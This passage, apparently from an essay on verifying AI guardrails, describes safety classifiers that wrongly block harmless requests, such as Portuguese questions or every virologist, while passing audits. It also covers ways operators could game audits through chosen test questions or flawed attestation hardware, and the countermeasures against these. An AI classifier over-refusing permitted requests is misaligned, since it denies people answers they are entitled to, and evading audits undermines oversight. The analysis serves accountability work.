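A guardrail could pass most of these checks even if it blocked harmless questions in Portuguese 3.5 times as often as in English. The operator could commit to it, the auditor could confirm that the same file handled every request, and the hardware could sign a valid statement for each wrongful block. Only a test comparing the two languages would reveal the difference, and someone would have to think to run it.

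Whoever chooses the reference questions has a lot of influence over the result. If none of the questions cover virology, the operator can pass while blocking every virologist. Scientists, security professionals and deployers could each propose questions, and the auditor would draw from them at random. The operator should publish its commitment before it sees the questions, and each new version needs new questions.

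Sealed hardware can fail without anyone noticing. An operator that found a flaw in the chip might be able to sign statements about programs that never ran. Commitments provide some protection, because the flaw wouldn't let anyone alter a fingerprint that outsiders had already copied. The auditor could also rerun a sample of signed decisions on ordinary computers and look for results that don't match.

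The computing time needed for zero-knowledge proofs depends on the number of decisions to prove and the size of the classifier. The service in the earlier appeals example would receive about 1,000 appeals a day. If each proof took 333 seconds, as estimated for the face classifier, four laptops could prove them all. But a classifier built from a language model, like the second stage of Anthropic's system, is probably at least hundreds of times larger. Until proofs at that scale become practical, an auditor can get the same answer by opening the committed file on the operator's premises and rerunning the request, provided the virologist and the operator both trust the auditor.
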